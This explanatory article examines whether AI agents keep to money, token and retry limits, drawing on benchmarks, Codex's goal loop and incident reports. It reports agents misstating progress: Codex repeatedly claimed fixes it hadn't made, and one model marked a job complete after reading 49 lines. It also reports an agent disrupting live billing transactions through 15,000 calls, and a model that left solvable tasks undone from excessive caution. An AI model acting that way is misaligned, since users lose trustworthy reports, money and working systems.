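The largest loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days because a fault made the program compact its history repeatedly. In another case, a component that monitored the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

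The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them. A second search, of 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords, found relevant reports in 12. Khan also observes that developers often fixed the faults within days, but never before someone had paid. However, an overrun that a developer prevented would rarely produce a report, so the catalogue would miss most of these cases.

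### How existing limits performed

Khan then tested five existing limits on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a budget of $0.02. Three of them, from the agent toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, capped the number of steps. The other two added up the cost after each call. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs, whereas Khan's own program never did. The runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they are closer to one result than to 30 independent ones. A separate test of Khan's program, with 160 runs that varied more, also found no overspending.

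The step limits failed because steps vary so much in cost. In a related test with a budget of about half a cent, CrewAI's limit let a Claude model spend almost 14 times the budget. The cost trackers did better, but they allowed the call that exceeded the budget, and spending under one of them reached 168% of the budget.

A single call makes a big difference with budgets this small, but GPT-5.6-sol's repairs at xhigh effort, from the previous section, averaged about four cents per call, so one extra call would typically exceed a $5 budget by less than 1%. A tracker that checks spending after each call is probably good enough for the login job, but a step limit isn't good enough for limiting spending.

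Like OpenAI's controller, Khan's program reserves the money before each call, but it differs in how it protects a budget shared by several agents. Suppose three agents check a shared budget at the same moment and each sees enough money for one call. None has recorded its spending yet, so all three make their calls. When Khan reproduced this with a budget of 0.060 cents and calls that cost 0.023 cents each, the agents spent 0.069 cents every time.

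Programmers can prevent this with a lock, which makes each agent wait while another checks the budget and reserves part of it. Khan's remedy is for programmers who forget the lock. It uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. The program represents the budget as a value that can't be copied, spent twice or used by an agent that has already handed it to another. Code that breaks these rules won't compile, so programmers find the mistake before the agents run. In Khan's tests, ordinary code with a correct lock did just as well, and a four-line counter was enough for a single agent.

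The limit on dollars comes from arithmetic. If each call's true cost c is no more than its reservation r, and the reservations add up to no more than the budget B, then:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

This holds only if the program never underestimates the input tokens and the provider respects the output limit, reports usage accurately and keeps its prices the same. The assumption about usage is the most fragile. The catalogue includes software that reported usage incorrectly, and the program can't detect this by itself. In a simulation in which the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs overspent.

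Khan warns that the assumption about output fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning beyond the limit. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, OpenAI counts reasoning as output and applies the limit to both, so the guarantee may be stronger for its current models than Khan suggests.

Cautious estimates can also leave part of the budget unspent. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a five-cent budget, the program completed 22 tasks and refused 18, with almost a fifth of the money unspent. With a half-cent budget, it refused every call to a Claude model, so it spent nothing and got no work done.

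### The case for hard caps

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison argues that services which charge by usage should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they choose otherwise. The argument concerns everything an agent can run up a bill on, including the websites and databases it creates, and it has four premises:

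1. Agents make it much easier to set up software that costs money.
2. That software can keep spending while its owner is asleep, so a warning email may come too late.
3. Most people and businesses would rather have their service return errors than receive a surprise bill of more than $10,000.
4. Anyone who disagrees can tick a box to remove the cap.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. An agent can rent a server with one command, and an alert does nothing until somebody reads it. But they depend on the cap acting faster than the spending, which account-wide limits don't always do.

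The third premise is weaker, because Willison states it as an expectation, without a survey or figures. It also compares errors only with a very large bill. A business might well accept an outage to avoid a surprise $10,000 bill, but not to keep a $50 bill from reaching $51. A shop that goes offline on its busiest day could lose more than the cap saves. The premise therefore supports a default cap well above normal spending better than it supports a tight one.

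Such businesses can opt out using the checkbox in the fourth premise. But an agent that sets up the account may also be the one that reaches the checkbox, so the cap is a safeguard only if removing it requires the owner's approval.

Current products mostly leave budgets to the user. Docker's software and Anthropic's Managed Agents set none by default, and a Managed Agents user can't add one after the run has started. Cloud providers have begun to offer caps. According to Willison, Google Cloud launched one in July 2026, and Amazon's cloud service followed in September with a limit, initially available to only some customers, that pauses a project for the rest of the month.

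### Half-finished work

Critics of hard caps can argue that a cutoff may leave code half-changed when going 20 cents over the cap might have produced a working fix.

Much of this damage comes from how the cap stops the agent. Pausing between turns avoids interrupting a tool call, and a run that keeps its files can resume if the user decides the job is worth more money. But a pause preserves only the run's own state. If the agent has changed half the records in a live database, customers will see inconsistent data while it waits, and the user will keep paying for any server it has rented.

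Giving the agent an advisory budget below the enforced cap is safer. For the login job, a developer might set an advisory budget of $4 and a cap of $5, leaving a dollar for the agent to finish its edit, run the test and report what remains to be done. Anthropic similarly recommends pairing task budgets with max_tokens, although max_tokens limits each response, not the whole task. The advisory budget helps only if the agent responds to it, which experiments on budget adherence can test. If the agent ignores it, the user is no worse off than with the cap alone.

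### Limits without a number

A hard cap also needs something to count, and an instruction like "ask me if you are blocked" doesn't specify anything countable. Users can cap something measurable instead, such as ten turns in place of three attempts, but Khan's results with step limits show how much a substitute can differ from what the user meant.

Even money measures only part of what users care about, since an agent can delete an important folder for less than a cent. Willison's argument still holds because it is only about bills, where the amount spent is itself the harm. It doesn't extend to scope or escalation, where the harm has little to do with spending.

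## Whether agents keep to a stated budget

To keep the login job under $5 without being cut off, an agent has to know what it has spent, predict what the rest of the job will cost, choose the most useful actions it can still afford, and stop if it can't finish within the budget. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might track its spending perfectly but use its last dollar on a fix that has no chance of working. Experiments on all four abilities suggest that agents usually spend less when they know the budget is small, but often still exceed it. Much of this evidence comes from small or older models.

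### Why success rates can mislead

Benchmarks often report how many tasks an agent completes under a budget, but that number is a poor measure of whether the agent keeps to the budget. In the invented runs below, two agents attempt the same five repairs with a $5 budget and an enforced $5 cap.

| Job (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed for $0.30 | Fixed for $0.40 |
| 2 | Fixed for $0.70 | Fixed for $0.60 |
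| 3 | Fixed for $1.10 | Fixed for $1.20 |
| 4 | Fixed for $2.00 | Fixed for $1.90 |
| 5 (no fix exists within the agent's scope) | Cut off at $5.00 in the middle of an edit | Stopped at $1.60 and explained why |

Both agents complete 80% of the jobs, and neither spends more than $5. But the budget doesn't constrain either agent on the first four jobs, so only job 5 tests whether they keep to it. On that job, agent A keeps spending until the cap stops it, while agent B stops on its own. Adding more easy jobs would raise both success rates and make this difference even harder to see.

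### Knowing what has been spent

A model has no access to its running costs unless the harness provides them. It can sometimes work out its remaining budget from other numbers, and Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *To Call or Not to Call*. They gave models 500 questions, one at a time, with an imaginary budget of $10,000 for web searches. They varied the price of a search to change how many questions the model could afford to search for. At $50 a search, for example, it could afford 200.

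One version of the prompt listed the price, the total budget, the number of searches so far and the number remaining. The other left out the number remaining, which the model could have calculated with one subtraction and one division. No model kept its searches under control without that number. When the prompt included it, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over the budget.

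Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept closest to the budget, followed by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Google's Gemma 3 and another Qwen model often went over even when searches cost more than $50. The price had little effect on models from Meta and Mistral. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, but they describe overruns only for the open models, which are older and weaker.

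Showing an agent its budget doesn't necessarily improve its work either. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair small Python programs under a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small open model. They ran each of 136 tasks four times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens |
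|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The unrelated sentence was a placebo that told the agent only that the task was one of a batch of evaluations. Stating the budget raised the success rate from 53.5% to 57.9%, but the placebo raised it further, so the information about the budget probably wasn't what helped. A countdown on every turn (58.0%) did no better than a neutral log message (58.7%). However, an agent with only two attempts has little to plan, so a countdown might be more useful in a longer job.

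The condition with a stated but unenforced budget directly tests adherence, because nothing stopped the agent at 1,532 tokens. On average, the agent used six times that amount. Most of the excess came from 121 of the 544 runs, in which the agent continued until it reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, more than 20 times the stated budget. Those runs probably account for more than three-quarters of all the tokens, so the typical run was much shorter than the average. Agent A in the invented table would show the same pattern if its cap were removed.

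### Predicting what is still needed

An agent that knows it has spent $3 of its $5 budget still has to judge whether the remaining $2 is enough to finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering research questions, making real software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and managing a simulated warehouse.

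The researchers first recorded each agent doing a task without a budget. They then replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after each turn to tell it how much it had used and ask how much more it would need. The model could give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible. The researchers recorded 128 runs per model for each kind of task except software repairs, which had 64. Because they supplied the amount already used, a model couldn't fail this test through poor record-keeping.

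For runs that eventually succeeded, they scored each estimate as follows:

- If the true amount lies between the bounds, the score is 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true amount, with a minimum of 0.
- If the true amount lies outside the bounds, or the model declares the task impossible, the score is 0.

Suppose the login job will take another 10,000 tokens. An estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6. An estimate of 4,000 to 9,000 scores 0 because it doesn't include 10,000. An estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 does include it, but also scores 0 because the range is as wide as the amount being estimated. A model therefore can't score well just by giving a very wide range.

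The estimates were mostly poor. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant's range contained the true amount 44% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. The best result on any kind of task was 50%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. When the models were wrong, all five usually guessed too low on all four kinds of task. A user who asks an agent for an estimate before it starts can probably expect the actual amount to be higher.

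Models that complete more tasks don't reliably make better forecasts. Opus 4.7 completed 72% of the software repairs and GPT-5.2 Instant 58%, but GPT-5.2 Instant's forecast ranges were right more often. Across all combinations of model and task, the correlation between task success and forecast accuracy was only about 0.35.

In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a formula that assumed future turns would cost as much as past ones. The models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would use, but often no better at predicting cost. A harness could apply the same formula with very little computation, but only if the number of remaining turns is known. That was possible in the warehouse, which always took 12 turns, but the number isn't known in advance for a task like fixing a login bug.

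### Choosing the most useful actions

An agent can stay within its budget and still waste it. To measure this, Wu and colleagues had models answer every question both with and without a web search, which showed where searching improved the answer. They then checked whether models with a limited number of searches used them on the questions where searching helped most. The match was weak and got worse as the limit rose.

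That comparison sets a harsh standard, because the models received one question at a time, with no information about whether a later one would benefit more from a search. GPT-5.5's result without a budget is more informative. On the questions about people and things from real chat logs, it scored 0.85 with no searches. When allowed to search freely, it searched on 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85. With perfect hindsight, it could have scored 0.94 by searching on 39% of them, so it searched almost as often as it should have, but frequently on the wrong questions.

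*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder choice, between cheap and expensive tools. It has 304 tasks, each with a budget and a price list. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and an automated "deep research" investigation 260. An agent can answer 72 of the questions from cheap search results, while 115 others need deep research. For one of those 115, the agent had to identify the comics brand that a song on a 1977 album refers to. The budget of 480 units was enough for deep research, but GPT-5.4 spent 228 on local and web searches and then gave up.

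In the team's tests, the Claude Sonnet agent answered correctly within the budget on 24% of the tasks, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on 17% and the GPT-5.4 agent on 4%. The Sonnet agent overspent on 74% of the cheap questions and the Gemini agent on 99%. The GPT-5.4 agent spent the least per task, but it succeeded so rarely that each success cost about 2,500 units, compared with about 860 for the Sonnet agent.

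The team also changed the budget while keeping the questions the same. On the cheap questions, average spending changed like this:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three agents spent more when given a larger budget, but Sonnet and Gemini still exceeded the smallest budget on average. With the largest budget, Gemini bought deep research on 19% of the questions, none of which needed it.

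GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake on the questions that did need deep research, rarely choosing it even when the budget was large enough. The successful route took about 322 units. With a budget of 202, which was too small for that route, GPT-5.4 never chose deep research. With 370 units it did so on one question out of 115, and with 644 on three. GPT-5.4 used few units, but the budget hardly affected what it chose to do.

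Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also attempted the tasks in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. The best of these completed 65% of the tasks. However, the harness didn't record which priced actions the agents chose, so the score doesn't show whether they kept to a budget.

### Prompting, blocking and planning

If an agent makes poor choices within a budget, the software around it can intervene. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 765 tasks, using two small OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano. Each task had a budget of 50 units and offered 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50.

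| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about cost | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prompt with prices and running total | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Hard blocking (three versions) | 0% | 44.9–53.0% | 0% | 52.8–57.7% |
| Planning ahead (INTENT) | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Prompting greatly reduced overruns, but GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget on almost a third of the tasks, often by retrying calls that had already failed. GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, stayed within the budget more often. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to excessive caution, since the model left many solvable tasks unsolved.

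Hard blocking prevented every overrun, and agents solved more tasks with it than with prompting. A likely reason is that an agent can switch to a cheaper tool after the harness refuses an expensive one, whereas a run that has already overspent can't get back under budget. Nabi and colleagues found that an enforced cap lowered success, but they compared it with no cap and counted solutions regardless of cost.

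Liu and colleagues' own method, INTENT, checks whether the agent can afford to finish before it starts spending:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A separate model simulates the rest of the run, assuming that every call returns what the agent wants.
3. The program divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success. A call that costs 10 units and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two tries on average.
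4. If the total fits in the remaining budget, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent sees the projected plan and has to choose again.

In symbols, with prices c, chances of success ρ and remaining budget B, the program allows the call if:

γ × (c₁/ρ₁ + c₂/ρ₂ + … + cₙ/ρₙ) ≤ B

A higher value of γ, the caution setting, makes the program reject more calls. The program also rejects any call that would exceed the remaining budget, regardless of the forecast.

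Because of its planning, INTENT used about three times as many tokens as prompting alone, and the budget of 50 units covers only the tools. The planning makes sense when each tool call is expensive, as with queries to a paid financial database. For the login job, where nearly all of the cost is tokens, the planning might cost more than it saves.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, took a different approach, in which the agent explores widely at first and narrows its search as the budget shrinks. Their program keeps several partial lines of research open and has the model score how promising each one is. It then picks one to continue, with a probability proportional to:

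(score)^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose one line scores 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the program picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left, this rises to 80%, and with a fifth left, to 97%.

The tests used research questions and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The usual alternative to the method is to make several independent attempts and take the most common answer. GPT-OSS-20B matched the reference answer on 33.8% of questions using the new method with at most five tool calls, compared with 33.4% using the usual method with 20 calls. In a test with ten calls, using the scores alone gave 30.9%, and adding the rule about the remaining budget raised this to 38.8%.

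This is good evidence that a program can get more from a fixed budget, but not that agents can, because the program calculates how much is left and determines when to narrow the search. It also generally spends the whole budget, even after it has found an answer.

### Stopping before the budget runs out

Lin and colleagues also used their replayed runs to calculate how many tokens an agent would have saved on failed runs if it had stopped as soon as it thought the task was impossible.

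| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

A false alarm is an answer of "impossible" during a run that later succeeded. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have ended these runs early, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good trade for someone running thousands of cheap jobs, but perhaps not for someone with one important repair. The savings also leave out the cost of asking the question on every turn.

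The models had useful information about failure, but they didn't act on it in the original runs, when nobody asked for it. Even when asked, they were often too optimistic. In failed runs, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth. Lin and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise impossible tasks more often, which suggests the problem can be reduced.

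Newer models also have trouble finishing within a large budget. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to process millions of records, such as product listings, within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The budget was far too small for a model to read each record, so the agents had to build something more efficient, such as a program or a small trained model. They could check their remaining time and tokens at any point, and were warned in their instructions that the harness would end the run at the limit.

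The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit. In 13 of these, the agent had already saved an output file, so reaching the limit wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the other eight, the agent hadn't produced the required file. Four of those eight runs were by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent noted in its reasoning that it needed to watch the budget, and it had a tool to check it. It then started a script that labelled thousands of records through separate calls to the model, without working out how many tokens this would use, and soon ran out.

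Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budgets but without the cutoff. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had chosen a workable approach that it couldn't finish within the budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 on the same task, and its score for extracting details from product listings more than doubled. But with the repeats in place of the original runs, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below the same model reading records one at a time, so running out of tokens was only one cause of bad results.

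A simple check for budget overruns would count a run as perfect even if the agent stopped far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, opened a file with millions of records but received only the first 49 lines. Despite a notice that there were more, it answered those 49 and marked the job complete with about 4.95 million tokens left.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and may manage a budget better. But these failures make it unwise to assume that stronger models keep to budgets automatically.

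### Computer-use agents under step and time limits

Tests of computer-use agents usually limit the number of steps. In each step, the agent looks at the screen and takes one action. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps, which are standard for OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks.

Some current models rarely reach such limits and others do so often. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports how many tasks hit a 100-step limit with an existing control program:

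- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 148
- GPT-5.4: 29
- Grok 4.7: 27
- Claude Opus 5.5: none

A new interface that also lets agents control the computer through code cut Gemini's count from 148 to 93. Agents therefore reach step limits both because their tools are slow and because they don't know when to stop. Opus 5.5's result shows that it is efficient, but not that it would respect a tighter limit, since the 100-step limit never constrained it.

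For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people divided 305 desktop tasks into smaller goals and labelled what agents did at each step. About a third of the agents' steps went towards goals they didn't complete. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps on goals they completed and 18.8 on impossible goals. Impossible goals were rare, though, and the averages imply that they accounted for only about 6% of all steps. Agents used far more steps on possible goals that they never finished.

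Time limits in these tests are often too long to show much about whether agents keep to them. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, allows 11 hours per task in its OSWorld tests and two hours in another set. Such limits mainly stop runs that have got stuck. To test whether an agent can keep to "finish within ten minutes", researchers would have to tell it the deadline and include tasks that would normally take longer.

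## Retries, persistence and knowing when to stop

Unlike a token or a minute, an attempt is not a fixed unit. An agent told to "make at most three attempts" has to decide what counts as one, count its failures and then stop, perhaps with approaches left to try. Developers often encourage agents to keep trying, because an agent that stops too soon is also a nuisance.

### What counts as a retry

An attempt is an action meant to achieve a goal, followed by a check of whether it worked. A retry is another attempt at the same goal after one has failed, so a limit of three attempts allows two retries. On the login job, an attempt is normally one or more edits followed by a run of the login test. Running the test beforehand to see the failure isn't an attempt, because the agent hasn't tried to fix anything. A mistyped command isn't one either. A fix that the agent abandons without testing should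 count, since otherwise the agent could keep editing forever and never finish its first attempt.

A new approach to the same bug is still a retry. Suppose the agent's first two edits change how the program compares passwords, and then the agent decides the fault is in how the program reads cookies. The next edit is its third attempt, because the goal is still to make the login test pass. If a new theory restarted the count, the agent could get unlimited attempts by calling each one a new theory. A user who wants a more generous rule can write one, such as "at most two approaches, with three attempts at each".

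Delegating to subagents can multiply attempts. If the main agent hands the login bug to a subagent, the subagent's attempts count toward the user's limit of three, because the goal is the same. If the main agent instead used each of its three attempts to start a new subagent with three attempts, the total would be nine, and another layer of delegation would make it 27. The main agent should pass on only the attempts that remain. A subagent with a different goal, such as finding every file that mentions cookies, has its own count.

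Attempts still count toward a retry limit after the agent has forgotten them. Suppose the agent fails twice, and the harness then compacts the history into a summary that omits the failures. If the agent tries three more times, it has made five attempts, but it may honestly report three. Writing a note to a file after each failure would prevent this, as would a counter in the harness. The harness can't recognise an attempt in general, but on the login job it could count each run of the login test that follows an edit.

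### Persistence and repetition

A retry is useful when there is some reason to expect a different result. Usually the agent has learned something from the last failure, such as which line of code caused the error. Sometimes an identical retry makes sense because circumstances have changed, for example when a server is no longer overloaded.

Repetition can be hard to detect because the actions may look different each time. In the forum thread *Codex has become almost unusable for me*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes a small task on which Codex repeatedly said it had found and fixed the problem, then admitted it hadn't. The user's remaining allowance fell from 100% to 10%, and much of that apparently went on these attempted fixes. A program that looked for identical tool calls would probably have missed this. In a plainer case, Codex kept reviewing the same data on a computer that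 a Semafor journalist wasn't checking, and ran up a bill of just under $500.

The harness can also cause the repetition. In another thread, *GPT-5.6*, a Codex user reports 25,000 calls with no result. After reading the logs, the user blames a loop in which the program kept restarting and compacting the history. A retry limit in the prompt can't prevent that because the agent doesn't decide to try again.

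### When another attempt is worth its cost

Suppose a fix is worth $20 to the user and each attempt costs $2. Whether to try again depends on the chance of success, which is unknown. In a simple model, every attempt has the same chance p of working, and before the first attempt every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

Each failure makes high values of p less plausible. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the agent should weight each value of p by that amount and take the average:

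∫ p(1 − p)^k dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by $20 gives the expected benefit of one more attempt.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $10.00 | $2 |
| 1 | 33% | $6.67 | $2 |
| 2 | 25% | $5.00 | $2 |
| 3 | 20% | $4.00 | $2 |
| 5 | 14% | $2.86 | $2 |
| 8 | 10% | $2.00 | $2 |
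| 9 | 9% | $1.82 | $2 |

After eight failures, the expected benefit of a ninth attempt equals its cost, so trying again and stopping are equally good. The agent only needs to consider the next attempt, because the chance of success falls with each failure, and if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either.

As a rule of thumb, the result also implies that the agent breaks even when the value of the job equals the cost of the attempts so far plus two more. Here, eight attempts have cost $16 and two more would cost $4, for a total of $20. So, at least under this model, an agent that has already spent more than the job is worth should have stopped.

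### Why a user may still choose three

By this calculation, limiting the agent to three attempts lowers the user's average gain only slightly. An agent that stops after three failures succeeds 75% of the time, and the user gains $11.33 on average after the cost of the attempts. Allowing up to eight attempts raises the success rate to 89% and the average gain to $12.34, but it also raises the most the user can lose from $6 to $16.

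The $2 also excludes the user's costs. A failed attempt may keep the user waiting and leave stray edits for someone to review. If this adds $2 per attempt, which is less than four minutes' pay at the average US wage, each attempt costs $4 and the agent breaks even after exactly three failures.

The uniform prior may be too hopeful as well, because some jobs are beyond the agent. Suppose a job is equally likely to be one that the agent always solves, never solves or sometimes solves, roughly the split that METR found for GPT-5 near its time horizon. If the uniform prior applies only to the last group, the chance of success after at least one failure drops to:

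1/(k + 2)²

That is 11% after one failure and 6% after two. A second attempt is then worth $2.22, just above its cost. A third is worth only $1.25, which is less than it costs, so with these numbers even a limit of three attempts is too high.

The strongest objection to this is that agents learn from failure. Suppose the login bug has three equally likely causes, and each attempt tests a different one. The chance of success rises from a third to a half and then to certainty, so giving up after two failures would be a mistake. A uniform prior can't represent this, because it assumes the chance of success stays the same throughout. Real debugging probably lies somewhere between the two models, and an agent that can name the causes it has ruled out has a better case for continuing.

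If the agent thinks a fourth attempt would work, it can stop, explain why and ask for one. The decision belongs to the user even if the agent has a good case, because the user may know that a colleague can fix the bug in a minute or that the feature is about to be removed.

### Prompts that make agents continue

Developers can make an agent more persistent by rewarding finished tasks in training, setting a higher effort level, or telling the agent to keep going. OpenAI recommends the last for GPT-6.2 Astra, which sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Waiting is sensible before an expensive job but annoying when the next step is obvious, and it can leave an overnight run idle until morning.

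OpenAI's guide offers sample text that developers can put in their prompts. In one sample, the model has to take the next authorised step itself instead of ending its turn with a plan, a suggestion or a routine question. It should stop to ask the user only in these cases:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- The model is "concretely blocked".
- The user needs to make a decision.
- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

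The list doesn't include running out of attempts. An agent might count that as being blocked, but it might also reason that it still has something to try. The instruction to continue could then conflict with the user's limit of three attempts, although the text allows the agent to take only authorised steps, and the limit rules out a fourth attempt.

Another sample is more forceful. It begins "Bias towards action, and persist until you've completed the task", and it bars the model only from taking clearly destructive or irreversible steps on its own. A developer who copied this sample alone would lose most of the exceptions in the list above. Neither sample mentions a number of attempts or an amount of money. A sentence such as "If the user has set a limit, reaching it is a reason to stop" would remove the ambiguity without bringing back the unnecessary questions.

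### Codex's goal loop

A prompt can encourage an agent to continue, but the agent can still end its turn. Codex has a feature called a goal that restarts the agent. Willison (2026) reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that OpenAI released the feature on 30 April 2026. Willison calls it OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", in which a program keeps restarting a coding agent on the same task until the task is done. Goals have been on by default since version 0.133.0, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Goal Mode*.

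To set a goal in Codex, the user types /goal followed by an objective. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends naming one objective and one stopping condition, and says that Codex can then work for many hours without anyone checking on it. The suggested wording tells Codex to complete the objective "without stopping until" it reaches a state it can verify. The guide also says that the text of the goal serves as both the first prompt and the test of whether the job is finished.

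Two bloggers have traced the loop through the program's source code, 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, and Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*. Their accounts agree on the main steps:

1. When a turn starts, the harness notes the tokens and time used so far. (A turn here is everything the agent does before it hands control back, which may include many tool calls.)
2. After each tool call, the harness adds the new usage to the goal's total and compares it with the token budget, if the user set one.
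3. When the turn ends, the harness checks whether it may start another. It doesn't if the user has sent a message, if the goal is no longer active, or if Codex is in a mode for planning only. It also waits if the last automatic turn contained no real activity, so that the agent doesn't spend money merely announcing that it will continue.
4. If nothing prevents it, the harness adds a hidden message that repeats the objective, shows how many tokens remain and instructs the agent to continue.

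In that message, OpenAI warns the agent not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task" and requires evidence that the job is complete before the agent reports it as finished. The agent can mark the goal only as complete or blocked. The user controls pausing, and the harness records when the budget runs out.

When the agent reaches its token budget, the harness sends a message telling it to start no substantial new work, summarise its progress and leave the user a clear next step. This doesn't cut the agent off, so the budget is advisory, as Vaughan notes, although the harness also starts no new turns. The harness records the goal as limited by its budget, not as complete. In Shi's example, a user wants to bring a website's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds, but the agent has only got it down to 130 when the budget runs out.

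The loop handles a retry limit less well than a token budget because it keeps totals for tokens and time but not for attempts. A user can write "make at most three attempts" in the objective, and the harness will repeat those words at the start of every automatic turn. The agent is therefore unlikely to lose the rule, but it can still lose count of its attempts.

OpenAI's rule for reporting a blocked goal may also conflict with the user's limit. The hidden message tells the agent not to report that it is blocked until the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. This discourages the agent from giving up early, but it can also keep the agent trying past the user's limit. An agent that makes two attempts per turn will have made six by the time it may report a block. Users can avoid the conflict by including failure in the stopping condition, for example "stop when the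 login test passes or three attempts have failed". The agent can then mark the goal complete after the third failure.

The coding program *codewhale-tui 0.8.63* has a similar loop. According to its documentation, goals have no cap on continuations because a goal should run "until done", not for a fixed number of turns. Without an optional token or time budget, the loop ends only when the agent reports that it has finished or is blocked, or when the user steps in.

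Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* shows that repeated restarts can use many tokens even when the agent isn't trying to fix anything. Relux, a software company, had a Codex agent waiting for other agents to finish. The goal loop restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, and each time it reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens of history. The loop's check for inactive turns didn't help, probably because polling the other agents counted as activity. The run stopped only when the model's provider refused further requests.

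Across 3,808 of the company's sessions from July to September 2026, the 52 that used goals accounted for half of all input tokens. People tend to use goals for their longest jobs, so the loop didn't cause all of that usage. Nearly 98% of the input was also cached, which made it cheaper. Relux recommends setting a budget for every goal and giving the agent a way to pause while it waits.

### Two runaway agents

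Two cases from 2026 show how much an agent can spend when nothing stops it. Mandiant, Google's security company, first reported one of them in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to a wider audience, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail.

The report describes an unnamed financial company whose agent looked for discrepancies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

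That is roughly $3.30 per call. If each call was one attempt, a limit of three would have kept the cost to about $10. By the rule of thumb above, the last attempt made sense only if repairing the record was worth about $50,000.

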